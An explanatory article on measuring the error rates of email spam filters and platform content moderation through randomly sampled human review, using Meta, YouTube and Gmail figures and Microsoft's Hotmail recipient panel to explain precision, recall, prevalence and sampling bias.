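# How email spam filters and content moderation systems are checked by human review of samples

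## How automated filters work and what a human sample can show

An email spam filter is software that judges each incoming message and then delivers it, moves it to a junk folder, holds it in quarantine or refuses it. A content moderation system checks posts on a social platform against the platform's rules and leaves them up, shows them to fewer people or removes them. An automated decision is any such choice that the software makes without a person deciding first. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day.

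Some of these decisions are wrong, and you cannot tell which from a log of them. To learn how often the software errs, companies use a known random procedure to pick a set of items, called an audit sample, and have people label each item as spam or good, or as violating or not violating. The people who label the sample are auditors, while those who decide live cases are moderators.

Counting moderation decisions doesn't show whether they were correct, so people need to label them as well. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. (The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.) In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Users may have posted more forbidden material, the filters may have become better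 at catching it, or the filters may have begun to remove innocent posts, and the total doesn't show which.

### The path of a message and of a post

Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* describes the fixed order in which Microsoft 365 checks incoming mail. Connection filtering comes first. It checks the sender's reputation and stops most spam. Messages refused at this stage never reach any folder, so recipients cannot retrieve them or complain about them. The service scans the remaining mail for malware and then applies any rules the organisation's administrators have written. After that, the content filter examines each message with a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort items into classes.

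The classifier outputs a score. On Microsoft's scale, 5 or 6 means spam and 7 to 9 means high confidence spam. By default, both go to the Junk Email folder, while suspected phishing goes to quarantine. Gmail's filters use several signals, including the sender's IP address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and what users have marked as spam or as wanted (Kumaran, 2022, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*).

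A filter acts on messages that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also junks more legitimate mail. Microsoft's *Exchange spam confidence level (SCL) thresholds* recommends that administrators watch the results and adjust, because content filtering "isn't an exact science".

The service can remove a message from an inbox after delivery if it later identifies the message as spam, and users and administrators can report wrong verdicts to Microsoft. The service permanently deletes quarantined messages after 30 days at most. If nobody has noticed a mistake by then, reviewers cannot audit the message unless someone kept a copy.

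Meta's software may first compare a new Facebook or Instagram post with banks of images and videos that human reviewers have already ruled on, and it applies the same ruling to any copies. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes these banks in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). Classifiers handle material that isn't in the banks. According to Meta (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system uses that prediction to determine whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person.

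Thresholds matter as much in content moderation as in spam filtering. Early in the Israel–Gaza conflict of 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for removing content from the region, and the Oversight Board found that the change removed a lot of content that broke no rule. In one case, software removed a post containing video of a strike in Gaza because of a classifier score, then rejected the user's appeal on the same basis, without human review at either step.

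Users can still report a post that stays up. Meta lets software settle a report without a person when it can analyse the content. Other cases go into a queue for moderators, which Meta ranks by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to violate the rules. A moderator who needs help can pass a case to subject specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work*.

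### Where human judgement enters

People cannot check every post. Users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, and Meta has said it has over 15,000 reviewers. If 15,000 reviewers divided just one billion posts a day among themselves, each would have to check about 67,000, or more than two every second of an eight-hour shift.

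The share of content review done by people is also shrinking. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI already did half of the company's review. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), people still write policy, evaluate the models, measure performance and decide the hardest cases. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees have since complained of skeleton teams and wrongful removals. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans. To check a figure like that, people have to label a sample of both AI and human decisions.

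Human judgement about the filter's work arrives in four forms: random audits, re-checks of moderators' work, user reports and appeals.

A random audit is the only one of them designed to represent all the decisions it draws from, because every item has a known chance of selection. It is also expensive. The Trust and Safety Professional Association's *Metrics for Content Moderation* notes that measuring violations across a whole platform requires careful labelling but leads to little or no enforcement, because most of the content auditors review is harmless.

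Companies test their moderators by having a colleague or a dedicated quality team re-check a sample of their decisions, or by slipping cases with known answers into the ordinary queue. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* calls the second method reverse quality sampling. Both methods show how well moderators apply the rules to the cases they receive. Meta fills its queue with severe, viral and doubtful posts, so moderators' error rate there is a poor guide to the error rate among the millions of posts that software handled alone.

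User reports are plentiful and cost the company little, but they depend on someone seeing the item and choosing to report it. The number of reports also changes for reasons unrelated to the filter. TSPA points out that a platform can change it just by asking for more detail on the reporting form.

Appeals come from people whose posts or accounts the system has acted against, so they mostly reveal wrongful removals and rarely reveal missed violations. Davy warns against estimating the error rate from successful appeals because people who appeal differ from those who do not. Appeals are also not always judged by a human. Meta said in March that experts make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that people could often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. Both could be true if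 few appeals reach the final stage.

### The error rates in one table

Suppose a platform receives one million posts in a day and somebody knows the right label for each one. The numbers are invented.

| | Violating | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,100 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Left up | 3,900 | 986,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 13,000 | 987,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 900 legitimate posts that the system removed are false positives, and the 3,900 violating posts that it left up are false negatives. The same terms apply to email, where spam takes the place of violating posts and the filter junks, quarantines or refuses messages instead of removing posts.

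Precision is the share of items acted on that were violations, which is 9,100 of 10,000, or 91%. Recall is the share of all violations that the system caught, which is 9,100 of 13,000, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate items that the system wrongly acted on, which is 900 of 987,000, or 0.09%. The same 900 mistakes make up 9% of the items acted on but only 0.09% of legitimate items, so the system can look much better or worse depending on which figure a reader sees.

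Prevalence is the share of views that go to violating content or, for email, the share of delivered mail that is spam. If every post left up had the same number of views and the removed posts had none, prevalence in the table would be 3,900 of 990,000, or 0.39%. But real posts differ in reach. Meta's *Prevalence* gives this as the reason for counting views, since one violating post may have a million viewers and another none.

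Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 99.5% in this example. A system that removed nothing would score 98.7%. The Digital Services Act nonetheless asks platforms for indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, without defining the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that regulators should interpret accuracy as precision and recall. These measures stay informative when violations are rare, and they separate the harm of suppressing lawful speech from the harm of failing to act against illegal content.

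### From a sample to an estimate

In practice, nobody has the full table. The company's software logs the totals on the right, 10,000 removed and 990,000 left up, but splitting them into violating and legitimate requires labels.

Suppose auditors label 1,000 removals drawn at random and find that 90 were wrong. The estimate of precision is 91%. A different draw would have produced a slightly different count, and the usual 95% margin for this is

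1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of errors in the sample and n is the number of items. With p = 0.09 and n = 1,000 the margin is about 1.8 percentage points, so precision probably lies between 89.2% and 92.8%. Meta's *Precision* describes an estimate of this kind, made from samples of content that the company had acted on, and explains the 95% through repetition: if Meta measured 100 times with different samples, the range should contain the true value about 95 times.

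Halving the margin of error to 0.9 points takes 4,000 labels instead of 1,000. The margin hardly depends on the total number of removals, so 1,000 labels give about the same precision for ten million removals as for a hundred thousand. It covers only chance differences in which removals were sampled, not the auditors' mistakes.

The formula fails when the sample contains no errors. With p = 0 the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the filter is certain to be perfect. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch 1995) presented medicine's standard remedy to surgeons who were reporting operations without serious complications. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no error in n independent items is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for r gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. For n above about 30,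 this rate is close to 3/n.

To support a claim that its false positive rate is below 0.05%, a mail service needs about 6,000 legitimate messages, drawn at random from all legitimate mail, with none wrongly junked or blocked. Spam does not count towards the 6,000, so if half the mail that auditors look at is spam, they must label about 12,000 messages. One mistake among the 6,000 legitimate messages would raise the upper limit on the false positive rate to about 0.08%, and the service would have to keep sampling.

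Rare violations pose the same difficulty. When Meta finds too few violating views to estimate prevalence precisely, it reports only an upper limit. It gives the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda, meaning no more than 4 views in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, supporting that limit would require a simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations.

### Why removals and items left alone need separate samples

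A sample of removed posts, however large, contains no false negatives, so reviewers can use it to estimate a filter's precision but not its recall. They can't estimate precision from a sample of posts left up, because it contains no wrongful removals.

A single sample of all decisions could in principle cover both, but it would waste most of the labelling. A sample of 1,000 posts from the million in the table would include about ten removals, perhaps one of them wrongful. To find 90 wrongful removals by sampling from all legitimate posts, auditors would have to label nearly 100,000 posts. Sampling the removals directly takes 1,000 labels, and the company can then calculate the false positive rate from the result. If 9% of the 10,000 removals are wrongful, that is 900 mistakes out of roughly 987,000 legitimate posts.

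Estimating recall requires both samples. The sample of removals is used to estimate how many violations the filter caught, and the sample of posts left up is used to estimate how many it missed. The number missed is hard to estimate precisely. A sample of a thousand posts left up would contain about four violations, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%, so recall could be anywhere from almost 90% down to a little under 50%. Wei and colleagues regard the cost of narrowing such a range as the main obstacle to reporting recall. Companies can reduce that cost by sampling more heavily where violations are likely.

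Removals may need to be divided further, by type of harm. Meta's *False Positive Volume* contrasts spam, where Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items a quarter, with violence and incitement, where it acts on fewer than 10 million. A single precision figure would mostly describe spam, so Meta measures precision for each type of harm, uses it to estimate the number of mistakes in each, and adds those up. Email is divided differently, into the inbox, the junk folder, quarantine and mail that the service rejected at the connection. Auditors can sample rejected mail only if the service let some of it through or kept a copy.

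## Choosing which error rate to measure

An error rate is a count of mistakes divided by some total, and the company that publishes the rate chooses the total. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed about 53 million items from Facebook and Instagram. That was less than one in a thousand of all the items people posted, but about one in ten of the items Meta removed.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives both the share of all content removed by mistake and the precision of removals, meaning the share that were correct. People produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of them, and removed less than 0.1% by mistake. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives the counts behind these rates as more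 than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total.

These figures are consistent. If 36.5 million was just under 10% of Facebook's removals, Facebook removed a little over 365 million items. The same calculation for Instagram gives about 125 million. "Hundreds of billions" must mean at least 200 billion, so Meta removed at most about 0.25% of all items and wrongly removed about 0.03% or less.

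Someone about to publish a post may want to know the chance that Meta will wrongly take it down, which is less than 0.1%. This is nearly the same as the false positive rate, because almost everything people post is legitimate. Someone whose post has just been removed may instead want to know how often Meta's removals are wrong, which is about one time in ten.

The smaller rate is also a poor test of a filter that removes so little, because it stays low even when most removals are mistakes. By the estimate above, if every one of Meta's removals had been a mistake, Meta would still have wrongly removed only about 0.25% of all items.

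Neither rate shows how many people Meta's mistakes affected. Social Media Today, a trade publication, puts the number of users across Meta's apps at 3.54 billion. If each mistake had affected a different person, about 1.5% of those users would have had something wrongly removed that quarter. The real share is probably lower, since people who post a lot are likely to have had several items removed.

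The count also leaves out some kinds of mistake. Meta calls this count false positive volume and defines it as the number of content items removed incorrectly. A disabled account is not a content item, so the measure excludes the wrongful account bans that Constantin reported, through which a person can lose years of photographs and contacts. It also excludes posts that Meta leaves up but wrongly shows to fewer people.

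Precision has since risen, at least on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong therefore fell by more than a third, from almost 13% to about 8%. Facebook's change of about one point is too small to interpret without a margin of error.

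Subtracting precision from 100% gives the share of removals that were wrong, which makes two figures easier to compare. A rise in precision from 98% to 99% halves that share, from 2% to 1%. Meta confused correct with incorrect removals when explaining precision. It wrote that at 98% to 99%, between 9,800 and 9,900 of every 10,000 items were "incorrectly identified as violating", but a later passage on the same page makes clear that it meant correctly.

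### Why one precision figure can mislead

A single figure such as Facebook's 91% mostly reflects spam. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Facebook removed 366 million items as spam at the start of 2025 and acted on 3.4 million items for hateful content. The example below uses those volumes with invented precision figures.

| | Items removed | Precision | Wrongful removals |
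|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 366 million | 98% | 7.32 million |
| Hateful content | 3.4 million | 70% | 1.02 million |
| Both | 369.4 million | 97.7% | 8.34 million |

If Meta applied the combined precision of 97.7% to hateful content, it would estimate about 77,000 mistakes there, but the true number in the example is 13 times as high. Meta would also get almost no warning from the combined figure if precision for hateful content fell. A drop from 70% to 40% would double the mistakes under that rule to about two million, but would lower combined precision only from 97.7% to 97.5%.

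Pooling the labels can also lead to an overestimate. Suppose auditors label 1,000 removals under each rule, so that they have enough labels for the rule with fewer removals. They find 20 mistakes among the spam removals and 300 among the hateful content removals, or 16% of the 2,000 items. Multiplying 16% by all 369.4 million removals gives 59 million mistakes, seven times too many, because hateful content makes up half of the sample but less than 1% of removals.

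Drawing one random sample from all removals would correct the total, but only about nine of every 1,000 items would be hateful content, far too few to judge that rule. Meta instead estimates the mistakes for each kind of harm and then adds them up. With this method, a company can label as many items as it needs under a rule with few removals without distorting the total.

The method works only for categories with enough labels. For the others, Meta uses the precision of the next broader grouping. A rarely used rule may then be given the precision of a common one, just as hateful content is given spam's in the example. How much this distorts the total depends on how similar the grouped rules are. Meta's precision measurement also covers most, but not all, of its enforcement actions, though Meta says it is working to represent the rest.

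### Fewer removals, fewer mistakes

The number of mistakes depends on both how much a company removes and how accurately it judges each item. In 2025, after relaxing its rules and automated enforcement, Meta announced that it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Nightingale. That percentage alone doesn't show how many posts were involved.

No one can tell how much of the fall in wrongful removals came from better judgement, because Facebook also removed less spam. Engadget reports that its spam removals dropped from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025. If precision had stayed at 98%, wrongful spam removals would have fallen from 14.6 million to 7.3 million without the filter getting any better at telling spam from legitimate posts.

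SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, attributed part of the improvement in Meta's early results to Meta looking for fewer violations. Social Media Today made a similar objection later in the year. The objection holds for the count of mistakes, which tends to fall when a company removes less. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, does not automatically change with the number of removals. But a company can still raise it by acting only on blatant cases and leaving doubtful ones alone, so precision can be high even when a lot of harm is missed.

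You need prevalence to find out whether more harm got through. Meta's proactive rate is the share of the violations it acted on that it found before a user reported them, so it would fall if users simply reported more. Social Media Today concluded from a 20% decline in Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment that users were seeing more of it, but the decline alone doesn't show that.

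Meta's prevalence estimates stayed about level in most areas in the third quarter of 2025, which is evidence against a large increase in harm. The estimate for bullying on Facebook rose, but Meta attributes this largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples, so we can't tell from that quarter's figures whether people saw more bullying.

### Counting views on YouTube

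YouTube's main published measure, the Violative View Rate, estimates prevalence, leaving out spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put it at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, or 16 to 18 views in 10,000. Three years earlier it had been 0.63% to 0.72%.

The rate had fallen to 0.08–0.09% by the last quarter of 2024, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. Nearly all of the fall after 2020 came between the second and third quarters of 2021, when the rate dropped from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%. Google notes that it keeps improving how it calculates the rate, so some of that drop may come from a change of method. Readers can't separate this from a real reduction in harmful viewing using the published figures.

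The rate also depends on the rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of revisions to the report, records that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the rate in early 2025. Some videos that had counted as acceptable now counted as violations. A platform can therefore look worse for a while after tightening its rules, or better immediately after dropping one.

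Like Meta, YouTube counts views because it wants to measure the effect on viewers. The rate can therefore fall without more removals if YouTube's recommendations steer people away from forbidden videos. That is an improvement for viewers, but anyone who wants to know how many forbidden videos remain on the site needs to count videos.

The rate can fall even as views of forbidden videos rise. If total views doubled while views of forbidden videos rose by half, the rate would drop by a quarter. The NZ Herald reported that when YouTube launched the measure, it declined to disclose the total number of views of forbidden videos. At the late-2024 rate, 800,000 to 900,000 of every billion views are of videos that YouTube's rules forbid.

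Small percentages also make changes easy to misread. Meta reports that the prevalence of violent and graphic content "increased by 0.05%" on both Facebook and Instagram between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, meaning 0.05 percentage points. On Facebook the estimate rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, so the share of views going to such material grew by about a third. On Instagram, which started lower, the share grew by about half. Meta attributes both increases to real-world events.

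Facebook's 0.20% for violent content can't be soundly compared with YouTube's 0.08% for nearly all its rules, so the figures are not evidence that YouTube is far cleaner. Each company applies its own rules and decides what counts as a view, and scrolling past a photograph is different from choosing to play a video.

The Violative View Rate doesn't count wrongful removals, so YouTube could bring it to zero by taking down every video. Google reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, but neither that total nor the view rate shows how many of those videos were legitimate.

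### Detection percentages that look like recall

When YouTube announced the view rate, it also wrote that automated flagging could detect 94% of all violative content. Taken literally, that is a recall of 94%. The NZ Herald reported that computers detect 94% of problematic videos before anyone views them, but YouTube had claimed only that it removed 75% before they had received ten views.

Google's figures for automated flagging on YouTube are percentages of the content removed. For July to September 2023, for instance, Google lists about 894 million removed comments and attributes 99.5% of them to automated flagging. The calculation leaves out comments that broke the rules but that neither software nor a person flagged.

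Suppose a platform has 200 forbidden videos. Software finds 94, users report another six, and nobody notices the remaining 100. The platform can truthfully announce that software found 94% of the videos it removed, but recall, the share of all forbidden videos that were removed, is only 50%. If users stop reporting videos, the published figure rises to 100% even though recall falls to 47%.

Meta's proactive rate works the same way. The hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines it as a share of the violating content that Meta acted on. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is useful for judging how much Meta relies on user reports, but it can't be used to estimate how many scam advertisements Meta never removed.

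### Gmail's two old figures and a newer one

Google has published less about errors in email. In July 2015 it announced that less than 0.1% of the mail in the average Gmail inbox was spam (a prevalence), and that under 0.05% of wanted mail landed in the spam folder (a false positive rate). These figures are more informative than most companies' because they cover both kinds of mistake, but they are more than eleven years old, and Google has changed the filter many times since.

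Google's more recent statements give a catch rate instead. In October 2023, when it announced new requirements for bulk senders, Google said Gmail keeps more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware out of inboxes. This is a claim about recall, and it doesn't show how much wanted mail the filter marks as spam, since a filter that blocked every message would have 100% recall.

Catching more than 99.9% of spam is equivalent to keeping spam below 0.1% of the inbox only if people receive about as much spam as wanted mail. Suppose someone is sent 10,000 wanted messages and 10,000 spam messages. A filter that catches 99.9% of the spam lets 10 messages through, so about 0.1% of the inbox is spam. If the spam rises to 100,000 messages, the same filter lets 100 through, and about 1% of the inbox is spam.

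The amount of spam a user gets also changes what a false positive rate means for them. At a rate of 0.05%, the filter sends five of 10,000 wanted messages to the spam folder. Among 10,000 spam messages, those five are nearly impossible to find, and hardly anyone would look for them. At the same false positive rate, a user who gets only 100 spam messages would find that almost one in 20 messages in the spam folder was wanted, and might reasonably think the filter was poor.

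### Which rate answers which question

The table matches each measure to the question it can answer, with a published figure for each.

| Question | Measure | Divide by | Published figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm do people see? | Prevalence | All views, or all delivered mail | YouTube, 0.08–0.09% of views (late 2024) | Wrongful removals |
| How often is a removal wrong? | 100% minus precision | Everything removed | Facebook, about 9% (mid-2026) | Missed violations |
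| How likely is a legitimate item to be wrongly acted on? | False positive rate | All legitimate items | Gmail, under 0.05% (2015) | Missed spam or violations |
| How many legitimate items did the system remove? | False positive volume | Nothing, as it is a count | Facebook, 36.5 million (third quarter of 2025) | Wrongly disabled accounts |
| How much spam or harm does the system miss? | 100% minus recall | All spam or all violations | Gmail, under 0.1% (2023) | Wanted mail or legitimate posts wrongly acted on |

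A company can improve any one of these measures by making another worse. Removing more posts usually lowers prevalence but also takes down more legitimate ones. A useful report therefore needs at least one measure of what the system misses and one of what it wrongly removes, for the same period and under the same rules. Meta's precision and prevalence figures for 2026 are such a pair, while YouTube's view rate needs to be reported with a precision figure.

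Recall is the hardest of these to measure because its denominator is the total number of violations, which no log contains. That is why recall was so uncertain in the earlier example. The denominators for precision and prevalence are removals and views, which software can count from the company's logs without identifying the violations among them.

Prevalence is no substitute for recall, because it also depends on how many violations people attempt. A platform that misses half of its violations can have the same prevalence as one that attracts ten times as many and misses 5%. Users of both platforms see the same amount of harm, but the first has a recall of 50% and the second 95%. That difference matters to an engineer deciding whether the filter needs work, even though a user choosing between the platforms can ignore it.

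Measuring recall in views is harder still, because the company would need to know how many views the removed posts would have had if it had left them up. Most of the videos YouTube removes before their tenth view might never have been widely watched, and a few might have reached millions of views. Any figure for the share of harmful viewing that YouTube prevented has to include a guess about those lost views.

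Spam that an email filter misses is hard to inspect because it sits in private inboxes, mixed with mail that people asked for, and often only the recipient can tell whether a newsletter or an offer was wanted. Google wrote in October 2023 that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If that is 99.9% of the total, around 15 million a day still get through.

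## Sampling email: the Hotmail panel of recipients

Because email is private, Microsoft asked recipients to judge their own messages. In 2003 its free webmail service, Hotmail (now Outlook.com), had a panel of more than 100,000 randomly selected users, called the Feedback Loop. Each day Microsoft drew one message at random from each member's incoming mail and asked the member whether it was good or spam. Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite's *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* analysed more than two million messages that the panel labelled from April to June that year. By 2007 Microsoft was polling over 200,000 people a day, according to Chang, Yih and McCann's *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*.

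### How the poll worked

Microsoft's patent on the method, *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, describes a mail server that checks whether the recipient of each incoming message belongs to the panel. If so, the server may select the message for a poll, regardless of how the spam filter classifies it. The server copies the message, marks the copy as a poll and puts it in the recipient's inbox with two buttons, one for spam and one for not spam. The original still goes where the filter sends it, so a panel member may see the same message twice. At Hotmail, the copy had the subject line "Junk E-mail Classification", according to ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*.

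Microsoft then compares each vote with the filter's verdict to find false positives and false negatives, according to WinCert's *Outlook.com and Office 365 Spam Fighters program*. It also compares it with the votes of other people who received similar mail, since recipients don't always agree.

The same votes train the filter. Word to the Wise's *Engagement filters for B2B mail* (2017) quotes Terry Zink, who worked on email at Microsoft, as writing that the filtering algorithm changed several times a day. A filter looks better than it is if engineers test it on messages it was trained on. To avoid this, the patent proposes training the filter on votes cast up to midnight and measuring its errors on later votes. Engineers can also run the newly labelled messages through several candidate filters and compare their error rates.

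In April and May 2007 the panel labelled 2,672,222 messages, 58.1% of them as spam, which left more than 1.1 million good messages. If the filter had wrongly acted on 0.05% of those, the sample would have contained about 560 mistakes, and the 95% margin of error on the rate would have been only about 0.004 percentage points. With that many labels, chance adds little error, but the estimate can still be badly wrong if the panel's mail differs from everyone else's or if members vote carelessly.

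### Choosing the members and the messages

Microsoft sent invitations at random to Hotmail users whose accounts were at least six months old, and nobody could volunteer. If anyone could have joined, the panel might have filled up with spammers or people who had strong feelings about spam. ClickZ reports that members came from 200 countries and that 60% used Hotmail in a language other than English.

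The patent describes how a spammer could exploit an open panel with no limit on polls by creating an account, sending it millions of spam messages and voting that all of them are good. With a limit of one poll a day, that account would produce only one false vote a day. The patent also proposes sending members test messages with known answers, and looking for members whose votes often disagree with a filter trained on everyone else's votes.

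Because the six-month rule excludes new accounts, the panel probably overestimates the share of spam in Hotmail's mail as a whole. Radicati Group's *An Analyst Review of Hotmail Anti-Spam Technology* (2010), a white paper that Microsoft paid for, notes that older accounts usually attract more spam because their owners have left the address on more websites.

Microsoft sampled members' mail whether it was bound for the inbox, the junk folder or deletion. A sample of inboxes alone would have contained no false positives. Including mail bound for deletion was especially useful because a recipient can find a good message in the junk folder, but if the filter deletes it, the poll may be the only chance anyone has to notice the mistake.

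Recipients know best whether they wanted a message, and having them judge their own mail spares Microsoft from showing one customer's mail to another. On its help page for the current version of the panel, Microsoft promises that members will only receive messages from their own email, but adds that it may review the contents of any message they vote on. Members can keep a message private by not voting on it, but the person who wrote it has no say in whether Microsoft may review it.

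The patent suggests stricter limits for companies that share their employees' votes with an outside filter provider. A company could withhold all good mail, but then the provider couldn't count false positives there. It could instead ask for the recipient's permission whenever the vote and the filter disagree. Those disagreements are the filter's apparent errors, so each refusal would remove one from the count.

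### What a report button misses

Clicks on the "report spam" button are a poor substitute for the panel's votes. Hulten and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that people are more likely to report messages they find more offensive. About 16% of the spam in a sample they examined advertised pornographic websites. If people reported 10% of those messages and 2% of other spam, pornography would make up about half of the reported spam.

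Spam reports also contain no correctly labelled good mail, which makes it easy to misread the spam. In the 2003 sample, servers in the United States sent about 53% of the spam but also about 59% of the good mail, so the spam figure alone might wrongly suggest that an American server was a warning sign. Chinese servers sent about 15% of the spam and 2.5% of the good mail, so a Chinese server was evidence of spam, though far from proof.

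In the patent's example, a few *New York Times* readers forget that they signed up for its emails and report them as spam. A filter trained only on complaints might block the emails for everyone, whereas votes from a random panel would show that most recipients consider them legitimate.

Complaints are least useful for finding good mail that the filter has junked. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page for bulk senders, defines the complaint rate as complaints divided by recipients and notes that it tends to fall when Microsoft filters a sender's mail, because fewer people see the mail. A newsletter that the filter wrongly junks can therefore have a low complaint rate.

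### Mail that never enters the poll

Chang and colleagues admit two gaps in the panel, one of which is that Hotmail immediately deleted a significant fraction of mail, such as messages from known spammers on block lists, before it could enter the poll. Radicati Group put Hotmail's 2010 traffic at 8 billion messages a day, of which the service stopped 5.5 billion as spam before delivery. Radicati didn't separate the mail blocked at the connection from the mail caught later.

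For example, suppose 7,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones arrive. The server refuses 4,000 of the spam messages and six of the legitimate ones at the connection. The content filter then misses 100 spam messages and junks three legitimate ones.

The whole system caught 6,900 of 7,000 spam messages, a recall of 98.6%. A poll of the remaining mail would give a lower recall of 2,900 in 3,000, or 96.7%. It would also give a false positive rate of about 0.1%, when the true rate is nine in 3,000, or 0.3%.

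Microsoft can't correct this by weighting some votes more than others, because the refused messages could never be selected for a vote. It would have to let a small random share of them through to the poll.

### One message a day

The other gap is that each member gets at most one request a day, so someone who receives 200 messages a day has no more influence on the result than someone who receives ten. The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects the estimated share of spam, assuming everyone votes.

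| | Light receivers | Heavy receivers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Messages per member per day | 10 | 200 | 29 on average |
| All messages | 9,000 | 20,000 | 29,000 |
| Spam among all messages | 1,800 (20%) | 16,000 (80%) | 17,800 (61%) |
| Messages polled | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Spam among messages polled | 180 | 80 | 260 (26%) |

The poll gives 26% when the true share is 61%. Heavy receivers get more than two-thirds of the mail but cast only a tenth of the votes.

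The repair is inverse-probability weighting, which means counting each sampled item in proportion to one over its chance of being drawn. A light receiver's message had a one in 10 chance, so each vote on one counts as 10 messages. A heavy receiver's message had a one in 200 chance, so each vote counts as 200. The weighted share of spam is

Σ nᵢyᵢ / Σ nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of messages that member i received that day and yᵢ is 1 if the member voted "spam" and 0 otherwise. In the example the light receivers' 180 spam votes stand for 1,800 messages and the heavy receivers' 80 stand for 16,000. The total is 17,800 of 29,000, or 61%, which is correct.

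The weighted estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the votes of 100 people. Its 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 messages drawn evenly from all the mail. Weighting changes the result only if heavy and light receivers differ in whatever Microsoft is measuring. If 61% of everyone's mail were spam, for example, the simple count would have been accurate.

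The unweighted figure of 26% is the share of spam in the average member's mail, which may be what a product manager wants to know. Estimating the share of spam in Hotmail's total traffic requires the weighted figure.

Another approach in the patent is to poll each member on a fixed fraction of their mail, such as one message in ten, but at most once every two hours. The fixed fraction gives every message the same chance of being selected until the limit takes effect. The limit allows about 12 polls a day, so members who get more than about 120 messages a day are under-represented again. Without the limit, the members who get the most mail would be bothered most often.

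Chang and colleagues report that internal Microsoft studies found the panel's mail reasonably approximated what Hotmail users received, but they give no figures for how close the match was. A sample close enough for training a filter can still be too skewed to measure a false positive rate of a few hundredths of a percent.

### Who answers

Few people seem to have voted every day. The 2007 collection averaged about 44,000 labelled messages a day from more than 200,000 people polled, a response rate of at most 22%. The 2003 figures also give a rate of roughly one in five. Some members may have had no mail on a given day, but most of those who didn't vote probably ignored the request.

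This matters if people answer some polls more readily than others. Suppose Microsoft asks about 5,800 spam messages and 4,200 good ones, and members answer 18% of the polls about spam and 25% of those about good mail. Spam would then make up about half of the votes instead of 58%. Microsoft can check for this because it also has the filter's verdict on the unanswered messages. If members answer fewer polls about junked mail, it can give more weight to the answers it gets about that mail. This corrects only for differences related to the verdict, not for the kind of person who answers.

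The invitation may also affect who joins. Softpedia's *Microsoft Wants Users to Become Spam Fighters* quotes the line "we hate junk e-mail as much as you do" from a later version. People who hate junk email are probably more likely to accept, and they may call a message spam when others would not. Random invitations prevent people from volunteering unasked, but those invited still choose whether to take part.

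### The panel today

Microsoft now calls the panel Spam Fighters. Members still join by invitation and are asked to classify at most one message a day. A long-standing member who writes the blog EmailKarma confirmed in January 2025 that the programme was running but couldn't tell whether it was accepting new people. If it isn't, the members' accounts are getting older every year and less like those of new users. Microsoft's *Fighting Junk Email* also lists volunteers in a "junk email classification program" among the sources its filter learns from, though parts of that page are old and still recommend Internet Explorer 7.

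Microsoft pools the votes as Sender Reputation Data, which it uses to judge companies that send bulk mail. *Microsoft Troubleshooting* (2024), a presentation by Validity, which certifies such senders, describes the votes as more reliable than complaint rates because a sender can lower its complaint rate just by sending more mail. Recipients who ignore the extra messages still count in the complaint rate's denominator, while the panel's result includes only people who vote.

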